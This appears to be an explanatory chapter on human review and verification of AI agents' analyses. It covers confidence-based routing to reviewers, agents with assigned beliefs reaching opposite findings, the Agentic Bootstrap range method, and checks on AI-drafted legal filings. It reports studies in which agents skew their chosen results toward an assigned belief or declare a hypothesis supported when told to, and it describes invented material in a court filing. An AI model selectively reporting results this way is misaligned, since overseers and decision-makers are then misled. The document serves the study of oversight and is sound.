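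Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this varies between agents. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answers, and any answer below a cutoff went to a human reviewer. They chose each agent's cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the agent and reviewer together had to be right at least 76 percent of the time, with 95 percent statistical confidence.

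| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination score of its confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases nobody reviewed | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy of agent and reviewer together | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 would look identical on a leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. On 10,000 cases, that is 960 extra reviews, or 80 hours at five minutes each. Claude Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence better separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

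Comparing agents by their review load at a single target can still be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, yet Qwen needed human review of 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax 33.9 percent. Agents tend to repeat a few round confidence figures, so the cutoff can move only in jumps, and Qwen's nearest usable cutoff sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different figures and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

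A bigger weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases, and the researchers simply assumed that a person would get 90 percent of them right. When they assumed 80 percent instead, the review load rose to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 41.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. People caught far fewer errors than that in several of the experiments with human reviewers, though on different tasks. The cases that an agent is unsure of may also be harder for people, so a reviewer's success rate on ordinary cases may overstate how well they would do on these.

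The refund company could replace the assumption with a measurement by planting errors among the cases its agent sends to reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends also recording how long each review takes and how often reviewers change a correct result. If they do so often, sending them more cases can make the final work worse.

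## Several analyses of the same data: when different answers all pass review

A refund has one right amount, but if the refund company's managers ask an agent whether a stricter returns policy has driven customers away, two runs can use different sensible methods and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. This happens with human analysts too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to examine whether soccer referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

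### Four questions and two sets of beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether AI agents diverge in the same way. They wrote two personas (short descriptions of a scientist with a firm belief) for each of four questions on which researchers disagree.

| Question | Data | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect public support for welfare programs? | International survey of about 152,000 people | For and against immigration |
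| Does coffee affect health? | US health survey | For and against coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Survey of about 51,000 US high school students | Believer and skeptic |
| Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affect body weight? | 5,912 people in a gut bacteria project | Believer and skeptic |

The researchers ran 20 agents with each persona, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its finding.

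On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned toward their assigned beliefs. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and anti-immigration agents tended to report that it lowers support. Their estimates of the effect of each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population differed by 2 percentage points of support on average. Among 42 human teams that had analyzed the same survey, the gap between supporters and opponents of immigration was 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real link, the agents still produced a gap of 0.8 points.

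In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap between their results grew as they tried different kinds of analysis, and grew again when they picked their findings. For example, two agents got nearly identical, slightly negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent accepted the estimate as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and changed the method.

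The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. An agent could use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow of new arrivals. With the other choices held constant, a stock measure cut the odds of a positive estimate by 89 percent, and a flow measure raised them about fivefold. Pro-immigration agents used flow measures more often.

Miao and colleagues then pooled 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review, including some from agents with no stated belief. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive, and 71 percent were negative.

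### What the reviewers could see

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported findings, and its pass rates for opposing personas did not differ significantly. The researchers also had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 findings. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three found no major methodological error.

These reviews show that both sides' analyses were defensible, which is a low standard. Reviewers had to pass an analysis if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable way to answer the question. An AI agent had already repaired some of the statistics, and the reviewers read only a summary of the method, without seeing the code or the other 99 analyses. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Individual reviewers passed 69 percent of the analyses on average, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on only 28 of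 the 40.

### Disagreement without a stated belief

Agents can reach different answers even if nobody assigns them a belief. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 Claude agents how trading in a large US stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that counted the dollars traded typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. Both can be true because the share price rose. The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95 percent of the variation in the answers.

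Most of the Claude agents found growth, so a majority vote would have reported growth. But when the researchers gave the same task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares. The result of a majority vote can therefore depend on which company's model does the work.

The spread was almost unchanged after the Claude agents reviewed each other's work. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The researchers found no analytical reason for the switches and attribute them to imitation.

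The evidence is less clear on how easily a stated belief biases an agent. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Telling the models that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for welfare barely changed their estimates. Miao and colleagues had used a stronger prompt, which reminded agents of their perspective before every round and made them choose one result from 100. Bertran and colleagues found only modest shifts when they described a hypothesis as plausible, but large ones when they encouraged agents to look for support. A manager's passing remark may therefore do little harm compared with a request to "find a way to show this".

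### A loan-loss estimate with four defensible answers

Suppose the refund company also sells furniture on three-year payment plans. After the first year, customers owe it 20 million dollars, and an agent has to estimate how much of that they will never pay. The company must deduct this estimate from its profit of 1.1 million dollars.

Accounting standards settle some choices. *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026) explains that the US standard counts expected losses over a loan's whole life, while the international standard, IFRS 9, counts only 12 months of them unless the risk has risen significantly. The company follows the US standard, but the agent still has to decide how many years of past losses to use and how much weight to give a recession. Suppose the last five years suggest losses of 3 percent in normal times, the last ten suggest 4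 percent, and a recession would mean losses of 10 percent.

| Past losses used | Weight on a recession | Estimated loss | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 20% | $880,000 | $220,000 profit |
| Ten years | 20% | $1,040,000 | $60,000 profit |
| Five years | 40% | $1,160,000 | $60,000 loss |
| Ten years | 40% | $1,280,000 | $180,000 loss |

The weight given to a recession decides whether the company reports a profit. Switching to IFRS 9, the international standard, would not settle that weight. IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9*, a paper for the board that sets the standard, says companies must calculate an unbiased, probability-weighted amount from a range of possible outcomes. They still have to choose the probabilities. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026) found that most banks gave downturns a weight of 20 percent or more, which is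 consistent with both weights in the table.

The checks that work for refunds are little help here. If the agent chooses 20 percent in seven runs out of ten, the majority answer will be a profit, but those seven runs are not evidence about the economy. All four versions will pass a rule check because their arithmetic is right and their entries balance. An audit will have no errors to count because none of the versions contains one. A reviewer who receives only the first version can judge whether 20 percent is reasonable, but won't know that the agent also tried 40 percent and the profit disappeared.

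### Fixing the choices in advance

The company can choose the weight and the years of data in January, before anyone knows which choice will look best in December. This stops people from choosing an assumption because they like the result, though the estimate may still be wrong. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that when analyses are easy to rerun, searching for a preferred result can become routine and largely invisible.

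Fixing only the quantity to be estimated is not enough to make agents agree. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in nearly 5,000 runs, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them, but the agents' conclusions still conflicted among the remaining runs. Miao and colleagues also found that the gap between personas persisted when every agent had to estimate the same quantity. Fixing most of the method worked better in one small test, in which Bertran and colleagues gave agents one soccer team's documented method. Although the agents were free to deviate, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

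The best time to commit to an analysis is before the data exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied research in which a language model labels the data, so a dishonest researcher can adjust the prompt until a false result appears. In about 73 percent of cases, settings that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next model released. In a test registered in advance, 6 of 7 false results disappeared. The threshold for a false result was only 3 percentage points, so some of the original false results may have been due to chance.

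The company also has to set a rule for drawing a conclusion from the results. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Twelve of the 20 plans contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those runs declared support. But the totals imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule did so too. A rule the agent writes for itself is therefore weak protection, so someone else should write the rule and a program should apply it.

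### Reporting a range

The company can also have agents analyze the data in many ways and report the range of results. In Miao and colleagues' method, Agentic Bootstrap, agents with different beliefs generate analyses, a review removes the flawed ones, and the middle 95 percent of the remaining results form the range. This cost about 100 dollars for the immigration question. The range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, because a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from surveying a sample of people.

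To show how unusual one reported result *t* is, the researchers calculate an *m*-value:

*m* = 2 × min(share of results ≤ *t*, share of results ≥ *t*).

If the company reports a loan loss of $880,000 and 3 percent of its analyses give that amount or less, *m* is 0.06. Of 897 analyses of the immigration question by human teams, 13.5 percent had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent that random choice from the agents' analyses would produce. The excess is consistent with selective reporting, but a low *m*-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because an expert may have a good reason for an unusual choice.

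The range also depends on which alternatives the agents try. None of the 150 agents in the trading study used a method that 58 percent of human teams had chosen for the same kind of question, so a range from agents alone may be too narrow. Including weak analyses can make it too wide. The number of analyses on each side doesn't show how likely that side is to be right, since repeating an analysis with a 20 percent weight a hundred times doesn't make a recession less likely.

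Gao and Xiao avoid much of the repetition by having one agent list the options, another reject the invalid ones, and a program calculate the combinations. This cost $28 to $96 for each of ten published papers. A spreadsheet would be enough for the four loan-loss estimates.

### Who answers for the deciding assumption

The company can put only one figure in its accounts, so a named person should choose it and explain the assumption that matters most. A single assumption often decides the result. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers. In 16 percent of the claims that reported an effect in a particular direction, a single choice decided whether the result held. The papers did not discuss 42 percent of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claims.

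The finance director could state that the estimate uses ten years of data and a 20 percent weight on a recession, and that the profit disappears if that weight exceeds 25 percent. An auditor could then challenge that specific judgment. Bailey's 2025 letter on loan-loss estimates, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL*, encouraged firms supervised by the Bank of England to assess themselves against its findings and share the results with their auditors.

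If two runs differ, the director also needs to know why. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), by analysts at JPMorgan, notes that banks often use "walk analysis" for this. In a simple version, they change one input at a time and record how far the estimate moves. The order of the changes has to be fixed too, because it affects the result. Between the lowest and highest estimates in the table, the recession weight accounts for $280,000 of the difference if the director changes it first and $240,000 if second.

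None of these studies tested whether a named person makes better choices. A signature establishes responsibility, and *From Process to Evidence* makes the same point about lawyers who certify their court filings. It describes Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material, although the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

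### Errors of commission and omission

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still present only one analysis, leaving out the alternatives. Drafted legal documents have the same problem with omissions. *From Process to Evidence* distinguishes errors of commission, which are in the text, from errors of omission, where something is missing.

An invented case, a misquotation and a misstated ruling are errors of commission, and a lawyer can check each against its source. In one test that the paper cites, citation-checking software reliably found cases that don't exist, but not passages that misrepresented real ones. The most sensitive checker found 83 percent of the errors but flagged more correct citations than wrong ones.

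A missing precedent is an error of omission. A New York judge called the failure to follow controlling appeals court decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. The paper argues that only redoing the work can expose an omission. This is true of open-ended research, but not of everything a document might lack. If a specification lists the clauses a contract must contain, a program can find a missing one in seconds. A second, independent search may also find a missing precedent with less work than a full repeat, though it may miss the same one.

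### Can an error rate vouch for one document?

*From Process to Evidence* also argues that the statistics courts accept for document review don't apply to a drafted document. Document review sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the required standard is itself a rate. A brief is a single piece of writing, and one invented case in it can be a serious failure.

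The argument is correct that a rate can't show whether a particular brief is sound. If experts redo the research for 200 randomly chosen briefs from one tool and find that 10 omit a controlling precedent, the lawyer about to file the next brief still doesn't know whether it omits one. But document review has the same limit, because a recall of 90 percent doesn't show whether the review missed a particular email.

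Statistical methods can help here, despite the claim that they don't apply. The 200 briefs are a sample of the tool's work, and the tool's omission rate in them was 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 9 percent. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a similar brief, and it helps the lawyer decide how much research to repeat. The paper itself calls for error rates by task for this purpose. The estimate is expensive to get because experts have to redo the research for 200 briefs, and a new version of the tool or a different kind of case may require a new sample.
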